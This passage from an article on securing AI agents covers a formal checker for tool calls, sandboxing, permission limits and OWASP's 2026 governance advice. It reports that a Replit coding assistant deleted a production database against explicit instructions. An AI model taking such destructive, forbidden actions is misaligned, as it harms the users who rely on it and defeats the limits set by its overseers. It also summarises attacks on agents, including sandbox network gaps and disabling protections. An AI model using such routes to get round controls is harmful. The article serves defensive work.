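meaning that the next state satisfies every rule. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $1,000 a day and has already sent $900 in two payments. The checker would refuse a further $200, even though each payment is well below the limit.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a money-transfer task and on an attempt to steal data from a simulated company over 12 rounds. No attack succeeded, and the transfer task produced no false alarms. The central calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average, so speed should rarely be an obstacle. But two scenarios are too few to establish a general success rate, and the guarantee assumes that an attacker can't bypass the checker or change its rules.

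It also assumes that δ correctly predicts what an action does. The Cursor attack would break this assumption unless δ accounted for the altered pager, and Amazon's network restrictions had a similar gap for DNS lookups. A formal check of tool calls therefore needs an execution environment that the attacker has not changed, or isolation that limits the damage when the prediction is wrong.

Isolation needs no such prediction, but it leaves everything inside the sandbox exposed. Against attackers who tamper with software before installation, the *Lifecycle* survey lists signed files, dependency scanning and reproducible builds. But an attacker who steals a project's publishing token can still release malware under the project's name, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM in March.

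These limits make the agent somewhat less useful. A fixed list of actions suits a banking assistant, but a coding agent needs a very wide range of commands. If the list includes "run a shell command", the typed field again contains free text. Labels can also block transfers that the task requires. An agent that books a hotel has to pass the hotel's name from an untrusted website to a booking tool, so the policy needs an exception, and somebody has to decide how wide to make it.

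Human confirmation can cover such exceptions, but only if the person sees information that is not in the text, such as the program Git is about to start or the products a shopping agent rejected.

Even a perfect permission system allows harm through permitted actions. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who is allowed to send email and sends something harmful. The agent that bought the wrong pack of Diet Pepsi would also have stayed within its permissions. A spending limit could cap the loss, but it could not identify the better product.

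Limits enforced outside the agent also guard against its mistakes when nobody is attacking. Help Net Security cites a 2025 incident in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. A filter for planted instructions would have found none. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, its error would have done far less damage.

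### OWASP's recommendations

That incident is one of the examples in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026. According to Help Net Security, OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of leading risks for agentic applications. OWASP also argues that organisations should not assign AI safety and AI security to separate teams, because the same excessive permissions can turn either an error or an attack into serious damage.

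Help Net Security's account also attributes the LiteLLM compromise to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, but the technical evidence points to TeamPCP.

OWASP's main recommendation is to match governance to the kind of agent in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes a grid for doing this, with six types of adoption on one side and four levels of governance on the other. The types range from AI tools that staff use without approval to agents that an organisation builds itself, and one type covers agents that write and execute code, such as Cursor. At the lowest level of governance, an organisation has no specific policies for agents. The second level covers pilot projects without defined limits, and the third requires a person to be involved in high-impact decisions. At the highest level, software enforces policies continuously and staff can pause an agent.

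If governance falls short, an organisation can invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. Fogel, who found the Codex flaw and co-led the OWASP work, says monitoring has to run as fast as the agents. The recommended measures include comparing an agent's live behaviour with its normal behaviour, having a way to stop it immediately, using short-lived credentials and keeping cryptographic proof of which agent performed an action.

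Reducing permissions has the broadest support from the eight cases. A narrower cloud role would have limited the theft from Amazon's sandbox, and a narrower token would have kept OpenClaw's attacker from switching off its protections. Short-lived credentials help when a thief uses them later, as with LiteLLM's publishing token, but malware still on the machine can collect the next one. Behavioural monitoring might detect an upload to an unfamiliar server, but probably not the purchase of a slightly different pack of soft drinks.

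John Sotiropoulos, another co-lead, warns that busy teams cannot use large amounts of constantly changing guidance. Sotiropoulos advises them to find their most advanced agents first, start with the riskiest work, and decide in each case whether to pay for better controls or restrict the agent.
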